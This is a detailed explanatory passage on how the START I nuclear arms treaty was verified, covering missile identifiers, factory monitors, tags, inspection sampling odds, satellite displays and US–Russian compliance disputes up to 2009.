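American monitors had worked at Votkinsk since July 1988 under the INF Treaty, while Soviet monitors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. Under START I, the United States kept up to 30 monitors, including contractors, at Votkinsk, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the operation. They recorded the identifying number of every SS-25 and SS-27 that left the plant. This gave the United States its own production figure to compare with Russian notifications.

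Monitoring at Promontory was much less active. Russia's right to monitor the plant ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States announced that it had stopped making Peacekeepers. The agency writes that the monitoring post "was to be located" there, which suggests that Russia may never have set one up.

### One missile's life under the treaty

Suppose Votkinsk completes an SS-25 after the treaty's signature, with the number C-204 on its canister and M-871 on its first stage (both numbers are invented).

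| Stage | Who reads the number | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factory | American monitors read C-204 | The number the host gave them at the portal, and the later notification |
| Travelling to a base | No foreign inspector | The notification after the trip should name a missile already listed at the factory |
| In service at the base | Visiting inspectors read C-204 | The number last reported at that base |
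| In storage or repair | Visiting inspectors read C-204 | The number last reported at that depot |
| Elimination | Inspectors read C-204, and M-871 if workers take the missile out | The pair declared when the missile was new |

The monitors at Votkinsk normally see only the canister number, since the first stage is inside. A notification also gives the United States the first-stage number, M-871, but it may be years before anyone can check it.

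At the base, inspectors can look at and measure the canister to confirm that it is the right type, but they can't then ask for it to be opened. If they read C-204 where the records place it, they know that the canister is in the right place. They rely on the declaration for what is inside.

Elimination is therefore the best opportunity to check the pair. If inspectors find a different number on the first stage, the owner must explain when and why it changed the missile. Inspectors cannot make this check on an SS-25 built before the treaty was signed, because it has no declared first-stage number.

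The procedures for eliminating mobile missiles were also stricter than those for other missiles. The owner of a silo-based or submarine missile could choose any method that made it unusable, but the owner of a mobile missile had to follow procedures laid down in the treaty and destroy the launch canisters in the open.

If Russia launched the missile in a test instead, it would report the launch and C-204 would come off the list. American sensors could confirm that a missile of that type had flown, but not its number. The parties therefore agreed on separate procedures for the used canister to help show that it was empty.

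### Tags that are hard to copy

American researchers had been studying more secure ways to identify weapons since at least 1980. They used the word "tag" for any mark or device that ties an object to a record and is meant to be hard to copy or move. Fetter and Garwin explain in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that if every permitted missile has a valid tag, a single missile without one is evidence of a violation. Inspectors can then check a numerical limit as easily as a ban, because they need only look for untagged missiles.

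A good tag is one that the weapon's owner cannot copy, or move to another weapon without leaving signs. It must also not reveal secrets or help an enemy find the weapon. A radio beacon on every missile, for example, would make counting easy, but incoming warheads could home in on it.

One type of tag used a random pattern that nobody could reproduce. Sandia National Laboratory developed a reflective-particle version called the "glint" tag, which had glitter paint over a serial number. The flakes settled at random angles, so each tag reflected light from different directions in its own set of patterns. An inspector photographed these patterns when the tag was new and used a computer to compare them with later photographs.

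*Tags*, by Fetter and Garwin, describes a similar use of surface texture on a tank. Inspectors could drill a small hole in the turret, record the roughness at the bottom, and screw a cap over it. An ultrasonic recording of the cavity would help show later whether anyone had tampered with it. For missiles, inspectors could record the arrangement of fibres in a section of a fibreglass canister, so that the canister itself would serve as the tag.

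With these methods, the owner can know exactly what the pattern looks like and still be unable to make another object with the same pattern. But inspectors need close access and time to check the pattern. They could save time by reading the ordinary number on every weapon and checking the pattern on only a few.

Electronic tags could be faster. In one design, each tag held a list of secret codes and erased each code after sending it, so the owner could not learn the next code by recording earlier transmissions. But Fetter and Garwin expected electronic devices to be much harder to negotiate than simpler tags.

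If inspectors tag a missile's canister but do not seal it, the owner can replace the missile inside with an undeclared one and take the undeclared missile to a declared base or repair depot. A fibre-optic mesh around the canister could reveal the swap, because cutting the fibre would interrupt a beam of light. However, Fetter and Garwin thought sealing canisters would almost certainly require foreign personnel on site and would probably complicate maintenance.

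### Why the treaty used ordinary numbers

There seems to be no published official explanation of why START I adopted production numbers instead of these tags, but the negotiating record suggests some reasons. The Soviet side would not open existing canisters even to read a number, so it would probably have objected to inspectors attaching a tag to the missile inside. A tag on the outside would have been less intrusive, but without a seal it would have identified only the canister.

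A foreign device might also contain a transmitter or damage the missile. Fetter and Garwin suggested that the inspecting side could supply twice as many tags as needed so the owner could take half of them apart. The owner still could not rule out every hidden feature. A number that the owner's factory already used avoided this problem and cost almost nothing.

Factory monitoring also made the simpler method less risky, because any missile leaving Votkinsk would pass the American monitors. Producing extra missiles unnoticed would require a secret assembly plant. Monitoring gave less assurance about missiles that left Votkinsk before the monitors arrived in July 1988, since the SS-25 had entered service in 1985.

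### What a copied number could hide

The treaty forbade an owner to use a number twice, but nothing physically prevented a factory from marking C-204 on two canisters. The first-stage number did not solve this problem, because the same owner applied that too.

Fetter and Garwin calculate how much difference tags that can't be copied could make for tanks. In their example, a country has 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites and adds 2,000 illegal ones with copied numbers, keeping tanks with the same number at different sites. Each week, inspectors choose two sites at random and check 10 per cent of the tanks there. Their chance of finding the same number twice is about 1.4 per cent a week, or about 50 per cent over a year. If the tags can't be copied, inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of finding an illegal tank in one visit to one site.

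START I's numbers were more useful than the tank numbers in this example because notifications also gave each missile's location. If inspectors found C-204 at one base while the records placed it at another, they would know something was wrong without having to find the second missile.

To avoid this, an owner would have to show a copied number only where the records placed the original. It could keep an undeclared missile marked C-204 in a secret warehouse. When the undeclared missile needed repair, the owner could hide the original and send the undeclared one to a depot in its place. Inspectors there would find a valid number in the right place. A glitter tag would expose the substitution if inspectors checked it, because the second canister would have a different pattern.

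Copying one missile's identifier onto another would let the owner maintain extra missiles at declared depots, but it would be awkward. Only one of the two missiles could appear at a time, and their movements would have to match both the notifications and anything satellites detected. Once the owner reported launching or destroying the original, the extra missile could no longer pass as it.

### From counting to sampling

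Without unique identifiers, inspectors who visit bases at different times can't simply add up the missiles they see. Fetter and Garwin imagine inspectors finding 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The total is 120, but some missiles may have moved between visits and been counted twice, and others may have been missed because they moved to a site just after inspectors left.

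A list of valid numbers makes it possible to learn something from a sample. Suppose that 10 per cent of the missiles at inspected sites are unregistered, meaning that their numbers are missing from the list. Each missile that inspectors choose at random then has a 90 per cent chance of being registered. The chance that all 22 missiles in a sample are registered is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times:

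0.9²² ≈ 0.098

The chance of finding at least one unregistered missile is therefore 1 − 0.098, or about 90 per cent. It hardly depends on the size of the force. If there are only 200 missiles, the chance is slightly higher, at about 91 per cent, because inspectors do not check the same missile twice.

Smaller violations require much larger samples:

| Share of missiles that are unregistered | Random checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding one |
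|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 22 |
| 5 per cent | 45 |
| 1 per cent | 230 |

A sample of 22 would therefore be good at detecting a large violation but poor at detecting a few extra missiles. This may be acceptable, since a few extra missiles would make little military difference to a country that already has hundreds.

Copied numbers reduce the chance of detection. If half of the unregistered missiles in the example have copied numbers that inspectors accept as valid, only 5 per cent of the force looks suspicious. The chance of finding a suspicious missile in 22 checks falls from about 90 per cent to 68 per cent.

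The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose missiles at random from the whole force, but inspectors visited one base at a time and saw the missiles there. If a country has ten bases of equal size and puts all its unregistered missiles at one of them, inspectors who check 22 missiles at a single randomly chosen base have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding any. They would do better to check a few missiles at each of several bases, but travel and the treaty's limits on inspections made that harder.

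### Missiles outside the declared sites

If an owner keeps a missile in a secret warehouse and never brings it to a declared site, inspectors cannot sample it. They could check every missile at every declared site and find nothing wrong. A more secure tag would not help, because no inspector would see that the hidden missile lacked one.

Fetter and Garwin propose inspections that would search part of a deployment area. In their example, a country hides 100 untagged missiles there. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding any given missile in the part they search. With four searches a year, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one missile within two years. START I inspections went to declared facilities, which did not include deployment areas as a whole.

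The main obstacle to keeping a hidden missile force was the effort required. A country that could not use its declared factories or depots for these missiles would need secret places to build, store and repair them. It could train crews with declared missiles of the same type, but a test launch of a hidden missile would be visible to the other side's sensors. More people would also have to know about the violation, and one of them might reveal it.

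Even at declared sites, a cheater could refuse or delay an inspection. Fetter and Garwin consider this more likely than inspectors finding an untagged missile, since a cheater would rather make excuses than let them see it. They warn that tags could make it harder to act on such obstruction if other countries came to accept only an untagged missile as proof of cheating.

A satellite photograph of a missile canister at an undeclared place would not be conclusive either, because the treaty allowed training models anywhere and the owner could say that the canister held one. The number on the canister could help only if the owner let someone go there and read it.

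## Checking declarations with satellites, displays and inspections

A satellite photograph is easier to interpret if the analyst knows what should be in it. Suppose one side declares nine mobile launchers in a small area and a photograph shows ten. Either that side has a reason for the tenth launcher or its declaration is wrong. Without the declaration, the analyst would have no grounds to question the tenth launcher. START I also limited what each side could hide and where it could keep its weapons, and each side could ask for a clearer view or send inspectors.

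### Interference and concealment

Article IX of the treaty, in the U.S. Department of State text, required each side to use its national technical means in line with international law. The official commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site gives a state's right to its own airspace as an example of that law. The ban on interference therefore protected satellites in orbit and ships on the high seas, but not American spy planes in Soviet airspace.

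Article IX also banned concealment that impedes verification by these means. At test ranges, a country could not hide its missiles, its mobile launchers, or which launcher a missile was using. Seeing which launcher a missile used helped the other side recognise a new mobile missile.

Away from the test ranges, START I banned concealment only when it impeded verification, and two governments could disagree about whether a particular roof or cover did. The SALT II clause on telemetry had the same weakness. START I dropped the condition for telemetry but kept it for concealment, presumably because armed forces cover their equipment for many ordinary reasons.

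The ban did not apply to shelters against the weather, or to cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. A crew could lawfully park its launcher under trees or netting, since a mobile missile is likely to survive an attack only if the enemy can't find it. Countries could therefore hide the weapons that were hardest to count, and other rules had to make up for that.

### Rules on where weapons could be

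Several of these rules limited the places an analyst had to search.

| Rule | How it helped the other side |
|---|---|
| Restricted areas for road-mobile launchers: at most five square kilometres, ten launchers and one missile type | Analysts could compare a small area with a declared number |
| No shelter space in a restricted area for more launchers than the owner had declared there | Counting the shelters gave an upper limit even with the roofs closed |
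| At most seven bases for missile trains, each with at most five parking sites | Analysts had at most 35 parking sites to watch |
| Spare missiles only at listed kinds of site, or in transit for at most 30 days | A spare missile anywhere else was a violation |
| At most 50 storage and repair sites for missiles | Inspectors could visit a useful share of them |
| Separate air bases for bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, with other nuclear weapons, and with conventional weapons | Inspectors could treat a cruise missile at the wrong base as evidence of cheating |

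The permitted places for spare missiles included factories, submarine bases, loading and storage sites, repair and elimination plants, test ranges, space launch sites, and the maintenance facilities of missile bases. Most storage and repair sites had to be at least 100 kilometres from bases for the same type of missile. This was mainly to prevent rapid reloading, but it also meant that a spare missile had to travel far to reach a launcher.

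The cap of 50 storage and repair sites ensured that inspectors could visit a meaningful share of them. Fifteen inspections a year could cover at most 3 per cent of 500 sites, but 30 per cent of 50 if inspectors skipped every missile base and airfield. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, neither side had more than ten such sites in September 1990, so the cap left plenty of room for growth.

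The treaty allowed each side no more than two missile submarines in dry dock within five kilometres of each submarine base, because inspectors could not count the warheads on a submarine in dry dock. It also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had once been building three such facilities, and pledged not to make them accessible to vessels of any size.

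Training equipment was a harder problem. Mobile training launchers had to look different from real ones on satellite images and be incapable of firing a missile. Training silos were allowed to be capable of firing one, because the American side believed that even very intrusive inspections could not establish whether a silo could fire a missile. The treaty only banned putting real missiles in them.

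### Displays on request

A country could ask the other side to bring launchers or bombers into the open, up to seven times a year in total. Each request could cover only one of three kinds of weapon:

- **Road-mobile launchers:** the host opened the shelter roofs in the restricted areas that the other side had named, and parked the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them.
- **Missile trains:** the host moved whole trains out of their shelters at up to eight parking sites, with no more than two at any one base.
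- **Bombers:** the host brought out every heavy bomber and former heavy bomber at one air base, except those it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations. It had to list the exceptions within 12 hours.

The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it. If a request arrived at midnight, the roofs had to be open by noon and stay open until 6 p.m. The requesting side chose when to ask, so it could time the six guaranteed hours to match daylight and the passage of its satellites. Under Article XII, it was not entitled to a replacement display if clouds blocked the view. If the host had to cancel for reasons beyond its control, the request did not count against the limit of seven.

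For road-mobile launchers, the areas named in one request could be home to no more than 10 per cent of the host's deployed launchers, all at one missile base. Seven requests could therefore cover at most 70 per cent in a year. The Soviet Union had declared 288 road-mobile SS-25s in 1990, so one request could cover 28. If every restricted area held nine, a request could name three areas, and seven requests would cover 189 launchers, or about 66 per cent. To reach that figure, the United States would have had to give up all bomber and train displays for the year. It would also have needed to choose at least four bases, because it could choose each one only twice.

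A display was better at revealing too many launchers than too few. Launchers training in the deployment area did not have to return for the display, so seeing seven where the data base listed nine proved little. But the owner had up to 12 hours to drive an extra launcher away, and Article XII did not require it to stop traffic in the meantime.

Displays could not take place at a site while the other side was inspecting it. Mobile missile bases in a dispersal exercise were also exempt for up to 30 days. After a dispersal in a real crisis, the other side could request two extra displays within 30 days, which helped it re-establish a count.

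### What each inspection tested

Soviet objections to on-site inspection had long obstructed arms control, as described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions. START I allowed twelve types of inspection. The table lists the main ones, with quotas and conditions from the US Department of State's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* and the official commentary.

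| Inspection | What it tested | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Whether the first set of declared numbers was right for a site | Once per site, up to ten inspections at a time |
| Data update | Whether later declared numbers were right | 15 a year, at most two at one site |
| New facility | Whether the numbers for a newly declared site were right | Within 60 days of the notification |
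| Reentry vehicle | Whether a deployed missile carried more reentry vehicles than its attributed warheads | Ten a year, one missile each, at most two at one site |
| Suspect-site | Whether a plant was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages | Each one used up a data update inspection |
| Post-dispersal | Whether a base had too many mobile launchers after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
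| Formerly declared facility | Whether a closed site was back in use | Three a year |

The other types covered eliminations and conversions, the closing of sites, and exhibitions of weapons.

Baseline inspections ran from late February to late June 1995. The commission had moved the start from 45 to 85 days after entry into force. Data update and reentry vehicle inspections began when the baseline period ended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on its precedents, reports hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

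To preserve surprise, the visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of a data update inspection without naming the site. The team landed at an agreed airport and named the site between four and 24 hours later. Within an hour of that, the host had to stop anything large enough to be or contain a relevant item from leaving the site. "Large enough" meant at least 97 per cent of the item's size in every dimension, so the host could not exempt a crate by making it slightly too short.

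Inspecting a base for road-mobile missiles took extra steps because its launchers might be scattered over a huge area. Once the inspection team named the site, the host had 24 hours to return the launchers to their restricted areas. This did not apply to launchers that were in the maintenance facility, moving to another site, or delayed by circumstances beyond the host's control. The team chose which restricted area to inspect only after the 24 hours had passed. It could visit one area and the maintenance facility in a data update inspection, and every area in a baseline inspection.

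A team had up to ten inspectors and normally 24 hours at the site, which could be extended by eight hours. The host gave them a diagram showing the location of each declared item. For most bomber bases, if fewer than 70 per cent of the aircraft would be present, the team could go elsewhere or go home without the inspection counting against its quota.

Despite their name, suspect-site inspections covered only listed sites. A government could not use them to enter an unlisted building, even if its satellites had given it reason for suspicion. The original list had three American sites (Ogden, Sacramento and Magna) and three Soviet ones (Zlatoust, Bershet' and Petropavlovsk). Factories could be added later, for example when permanent monitoring ended there.

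### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It verifies that their declarations are correct and complete, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything it should.

START I's inspections mainly tested whether declarations were correct. They could also test whether declarations were complete for a declared site, because inspectors could, with some exceptions, look for undeclared missiles in any building there large enough to hold one. Elsewhere in the country, each side relied on its own intelligence, helped by the rules on permitted locations and the monitors at missile factories.

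### Three ways to cheat

Three invented cases show how the methods worked together. In the first, a country declares 36 road-mobile launchers with missiles at a base, nine in each of four restricted areas, but has 39 there. In the second, it hides 40 missiles in an undeclared warehouse. In the third, it lists 200 silo missiles at four warheads each but puts six on 40 of them.

| Source of evidence | Three extra launchers and missiles | Forty hidden missiles | Extra warheads |
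|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and notifications alone | No, if the false records are consistent | No, for the same reason | No |
| Satellites | Yes, if the extra launchers are in view | Only if they photograph a missile or suspicious activity | No |
| Displays | Yes, if the extra launchers stay in the area | No | No |
| Inspections | Yes, if the team picks the right area | No | Yes, if the team picks an overloaded missile |
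| Unique identifiers | Yes, if inspectors find a missing or misplaced number | No, while the missiles stay hidden | No |
| Factory monitors | Yes, if the missiles came through a monitored exit | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Telemetry | No | No | Only if the owner tests the missile with six |

If the owner of the three extra launchers brings all 39 back when inspectors name the base and puts the extra three in one restricted area, the inspectors have a one-in-four chance of choosing that area. Spreading the three over separate areas raises the chance that the inspectors will choose an area with an extra launcher to three in four. The owner can't move them after the inspectors have chosen, because the other areas stay closed to departing launchers for another six hours.

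The owner could instead leave the extra launchers in the forest. But the base's other launchers should now be in their restricted areas, so the owner would have to explain a satellite photograph of even one launcher outside them. It may be able to hide the extra launchers under netting, which the treaty allows in deployment areas. It could also claim that a photographed launcher was moving to another base, but it would have had to announce the move at least 24 hours before it began.

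Visits to declared sites cannot find the missiles in the warehouse. If the factory monitors never saw them either, only intelligence from outside the treaty's procedures could reveal them. A satellite might photograph a missile during loading, or someone involved might disclose the scheme. The location rules would make such evidence more useful, since the other side would not have to prove that the country had exceeded any numerical limit. But the other side would still have no right under Article XI to inspect the warehouse.

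The extra warheads are invisible from above, so a reentry vehicle inspection offers the best chance of finding them. Starting no later than an hour after the team names a base, the host must keep closed silos closed and may not begin removing or installing front sections in open ones. The team then picks a missile. If all ten inspections in a year go to randomly chosen missiles of this type, the chance of finding an overloaded one is about 89 per cent. That chance falls to about 40 per cent if the country has overloaded only ten missiles.

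One missile with five reentry vehicles would be enough to prove a violation. But inspectors would learn only what the missile was carrying that day. If it carried four but had room for six, the owner could add two in a crisis, and the inspection would not show how quickly.

### Who did the work of a neutral verifier

No international agency did any of this work. The table compares START I with the IAEA, which works for its member states as a group.

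| Task | IAEA | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | States send declarations to the agency | Each side sent declarations to the other and ran its own satellites and receivers |
| Inspect | The agency's inspectors | Citizens of the side making the inspection |
| Analyse | The agency's staff | Each government's own experts |
| Judge | A board of member governments, advised by the staff | Each government for itself, with disputes going to a commission of the parties |
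| Inform others | Reports to members and, in serious cases, the UN Security Council | Each government, within the treaty's secrecy rules |

The two systems differ most in the last two tasks. Under START I, a government could conclude that the other had cheated, but no higher body could confirm this. The commission could meet to resolve compliance questions, but it could not overrule a party that disagreed.

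A neutral agency also takes time to build. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. By the time of START I, the United States and the Soviet Union already had satellites, analysts and experience of inspecting each other under the INF Treaty.

### Is national monitoring fair?

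The United States and Russia both had reconnaissance satellites, but Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had far less monitoring equipment of their own. A state gains little from the right to request a display if it has no satellite to observe it.

START I reduced this inequality by giving both sides the same inspection quotas and right to data. A government with poor receivers still got the telemetry tapes, though it had fewer intercepts to check them against. The host paid for the inspectors' food, lodging and transport inside the country, and the US Department of State text allowed inspection teams to include citizens of several parties. A state without satellites could therefore check a declared base fairly well but would have had little chance of finding an undeclared one.

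National monitoring also leaves each government to judge evidence in which it has a stake. It may exaggerate a doubtful finding if it wants to leave a treaty, or play down a real violation if it wants to keep one. The inspection procedures gave some protection against disputes over the basic facts. A member of each side signed every measurement as soon as the inspectors took it, and both sides accepted differences of up to 3 per cent from the declared size or weight. Only the host could use a camera, but inspectors could ask it to photograph a disputed object or building. The host took two photographs so that each side could keep one. If a question remained, the inspection report included both sides' explanations.

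Two governments could still agree on a measurement and disagree about whether it showed a violation. A neutral agency might be a more trustworthy judge, but its member governments often control the most sensitive decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a member request that the convention's own inspectors carry out a "challenge inspection" on another member's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place. Governments may have had no good reason to request one, or they may have thought the political consequences would be too serious.

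Other countries also had an interest in the results. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers had promised all members to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race, and the preamble to START I refers to that promise. But the other members could not see the site diagrams or telemetry tapes, and inspectors could not disclose what they learned without their own government's consent, even after leaving the job.

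Secrecy helped make the exchange possible, since the Soviet Union had insisted on keeping coordinates and diagrams from the public. It did little harm to verification between the parties, who had the evidence they needed to decide whether to keep reducing their forces. Other countries had to assume that if one rival caught the other cheating, it would say so. That assumption is reasonable when the rivals have something to gain from exposing each other, but much less so when both want to protect the treaty or their intelligence sources.

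## Compliance disputes and the record from 1994 to 2009

A government that suspected a breach of START I could take its complaint to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Article XV required the parties to meet there whenever one of them asked. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* notes that they could also use any other appropriate forum. They discussed many complaints through embassies and at political meetings.

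### What the commission could change

The commission began work before the treaty entered into force. Its first joint statement dates from 19 December 1991, a week before the Soviet Union dissolved, and its thirtieth session ended in May 2007. It could rewrite technical provisions without a formal amendment if the change made the treaty work better and did not affect substantive rights. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 55 numbered agreements, and a separate series of joint statements covered smaller points.

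Every party had to consent before an agreement took effect. To keep this rule from stalling a commission of five states, the parties agreed in October 1992 that silence could count as consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* contains the procedure. A party that had not signed an agreement had 30 days to object in a diplomatic note. If it did not object, it was taken to have consented, unless a signatory had ruled out silent consent for that agreement. A party that objected had to attend the next session unless the parties settled the matter first.

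The commission also needed the accused party's consent, so it could not rule against anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, if talks failed, the complaining government could change its own forces in response or, in the extreme, leave the treaty.

The commission was more useful for correcting declared data, as it did in its second agreement, also from October 1992. The Soviet Union had declared 60 spare missiles for mobile launchers, and the agreement raised this to 66 by adding six SS-24s of the version built for silos. It also corrected the United States' count of Minuteman II training silos at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which was one too high. The original entry gave the SS-18's length in its canister as 38.9 metres and noted only that this depended on the variant. The agreement added that two of the three variants measured 35.7 metres, so that inspectors would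 know what to expect.

A joint statement of April 1993 covered training missiles, which inspectors could mistake for real ones. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, a training Peacekeeper had a hole at least 25 millimetres wide drilled through the first-stage casing into the inert propellant. A training Minuteman II or III had a triangular notch at least ten centimetres high in one nozzle. Training SS-24s and SS-25s had two holes in the canister and a third in the first stage, behind one of the canister holes. An owner who claimed that a canister held only a training model now had to be able to show these marks.

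When the parties could not agree on what the treaty meant, they often settled on a practical arrangement that a government would accept "as a matter of policy" while keeping its legal position. For example, the United States believed that mobile launchers with training missiles were allowed only at training facilities, while Russia believed they were allowed at any declared site. In 1999 the United States said it would not object to up to 20 of them at the Plesetsk test range, but it withdrew that statement a year later.

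### Reductions and inspections

The United States and Russia both met the treaty's final ceilings by the 4 December 2001 deadline, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005). The table shows the change on the former Soviet side.

| | Soviet Union, 1990 | Final limit | Four successor states, 2001 |
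|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,136 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,271 | 6,000 | 5,518 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 9,416 | 4,900 | 4,894 |
| Deployed heavy ICBMs | 308 | 154 | 150 |

Attributed warheads fell by 46 per cent and delivery vehicles by 55 per cent. Some of this reduction came from the breakup of the Soviet Union. Of the 158 heavy-missile silos eliminated, 104 were in Kazakhstan, which had given up nuclear weapons.

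The United States hosted 30 inspections a year in 2002 and 2003. The annual quotas for data update, reentry vehicle and formerly declared facility inspections add up to 28, so its treaty partners were probably using most of their rights. At that rate, they would have carried out more than 400 inspections in the United States over the life of the treaty, though this estimate is rough because the baseline inspections made 1995 an unusual year. The department's chapter on START gives no comparable figure for American inspections in the former Soviet Union.

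### Warheads under covers

The most persistent disputes concerned reentry vehicle inspections. Inspectors had 15 minutes to view the front section of a missile, and the host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design. Inspectors were still supposed to be able to check that the missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it.

American inspectors found some Russian covers too large for them to confirm how many reentry vehicles a missile carried. Some front sections also held additional covered objects that Russia said were not reentry vehicles. In 1995 Russia affirmed that it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002), but the problem continued. Russia let inspectors use radiation detectors to show that the objects were not nuclear. This helped in some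 cases, but START I also counted reentry vehicles without nuclear warheads, so the absence of radiation did not prove that an object was not a reentry vehicle.

For the SS-25, which counted as one warhead, the two sides found a way around the cover. In February 2006 Russia gave American inspectors a demonstration at the Vypolzovo missile base, and both sides recorded the dimensions of the cover, which was 229 centimetres long and up to 134 across. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out what happened at later inspections:

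1. Russian escorts threaded a cable through the rear frame of the cover so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors sealed the ends.
2. The inspectors measured the cover before the escorts fitted it.
3. A sealed cord tied to the frame hung out where the inspectors could see it during their 15 minutes.
4. Afterwards, they checked that all the seals were intact.

If the average measurements were within 5 per cent of those from the demonstration, the inspectors wrote that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of reentry vehicles. They had established, without counting the vehicles, that the cover and its position were the same as in the demonstration, which had presumably satisfied them that there was no room for a second vehicle.

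Russian inspectors had the same difficulty with American missiles. After they complained about the three-warhead Minuteman III, the Americans let them look through view ports at the lower part of the front section and lifted parts of a safety screen. They also loosened the cords on the soft covers so that the cloth draped over the vehicles, which showed that the covers were not hanging over empty space. Russia also questioned how the United States had presented a Peacekeeper at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in April 1997. The United States replied with a photograph and promised to prepare future front sections in the same way.

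The Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that counted as carrying eight warheads, took longer. The United States held a demonstration at Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) provided that base staff would then measure the distance between the top of the hard cover and the top of the third-stage motor while inspectors watched. The result had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the configuration. The inspectors again recorded an indirect confirmation.

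### Mobile launchers and their canisters

The State Department made its firmest accusation in 2005 over new road-mobile launchers. A launcher counted under the treaty once it first left its factory, and Russia had five days to report its departure. But Russia had moved some launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without reporting that they had left. The department did not disclose in its public report how the United States knew. The most likely source is satellite images of launchers that Russia had not reported, since permanent monitors watched missile factories but not launcher factories. The department included no Russian defence in the report and found that Russia "continues to violate" the rules.

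The second dispute arose because Russia lacked the money to finish the shelters in one restricted area at each of two SS-25 bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola. It kept nine launchers at each base in the maintenance facility instead. The declared data placed these launchers in the restricted areas, and American inspectors could not carry out some inspections. In August 2000 the United States accepted a Russian proposal that opened the relevant part of the maintenance facility to warhead inspections and satellite displays. Each inspection or display also had to cover any structures in the unfinished restricted area at the same time, which made it harder to keep a second set of launchers there.

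Russia later moved the missiles away and closed the restricted areas. In 2005 the U.S. Department of State considered the matter closed, although it still found that the practice had violated the treaty.

Russia also stopped American inspectors from measuring some missile canisters on mobile launchers to confirm the missile type. In March 2002 it agreed to allow one measurement a year of an SS-25 canister on a road-mobile launcher, and one for each variant of the missile. It also agreed to supply photographs of parts that linked each variant's canister to its launcher. By the time of the 2005 report, the two sides had not applied the arrangement to the newer SS-27. The report found that Russia had broken the rules by refusing measurements of SS-24s on trains, but did not mention a settlement.

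### Missing telemetry

The United States complained that Russia had not handed over all the required telemetry materials for some flight tests. Such gaps were easy to notice because each side was notified of the other's launches and so knew when a package was due. The 2005 report found a breach "in some instances" but did not identify the tests or give Russia's explanation.

The commission had worked on the quality of the exchange for years. In 1996 the parties agreed to send complaints about tapes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and to handle questions about interpretive data and acceleration profiles through diplomatic channels. In 1998 the United States adopted a Russian paper as its model for the engineering estimates in its acceleration profiles and said it would mark those estimates clearly.

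Russia complained about telemetry too. According to The Hindu, Moscow said in August 2010 that the United States had refused to provide data on some Trident II launches by claiming that the missiles belonged to Britain, which uses the same type. Russia would have been able to see the tests, so the dispute was over who owned the missiles and whether START I covered them.

### Converted silos, bombers and the Peacekeeper

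Several Russian complaints concerned weapons that the United States said it had converted to other uses. The United States had converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California into launchers for missile-defence interceptors, which Russia considered contrary to the treaty. The United States maintained that it had complied fully. The two countries dealt with the issue only in the next treaty, which banned further conversions of this kind.

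Russia also doubted that the United States had permanently converted its B-1 bombers to conventional missions. The United States had fixed covers over the attachment points for external weapons and opened all its deployed B-1s to inspection. When a design fault forced it to replace the covers in 1996, it told Russia beforehand what would look different. Russia still argued in 2010 that no conclusive evidence ruled out the bombers' return to nuclear missions. Inspectors could see what an aircraft was equipped to carry that day, but not how easily the Air Force could change it back.

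Because the treaty listed the Peacekeeper as a mobile missile, the two sides disagreed about how the United States had to destroy it. Russia wanted the complete missile eliminated, with verification. The United States replied that only the first stage counted as the missile under the treaty. Both governments restated these positions in December 2000, when the commission approved a phased procedure for destroying SS-24s in Ukraine, but they did not settle the dispute.

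### Two American reports and a Russian reply

The 2005 report was the first to describe the START disputes in such detail, because American law required the department to publicly identify every compliance question it could. During the period the report covered, mostly 2002 and 2003, the United States raised six new issues and considered four of them closed. The report attributed several older disputes to different interpretations of the complicated inspection rules. It also acknowledged that the United States had made some errors under its arms control agreements, but found the country in full compliance with START.

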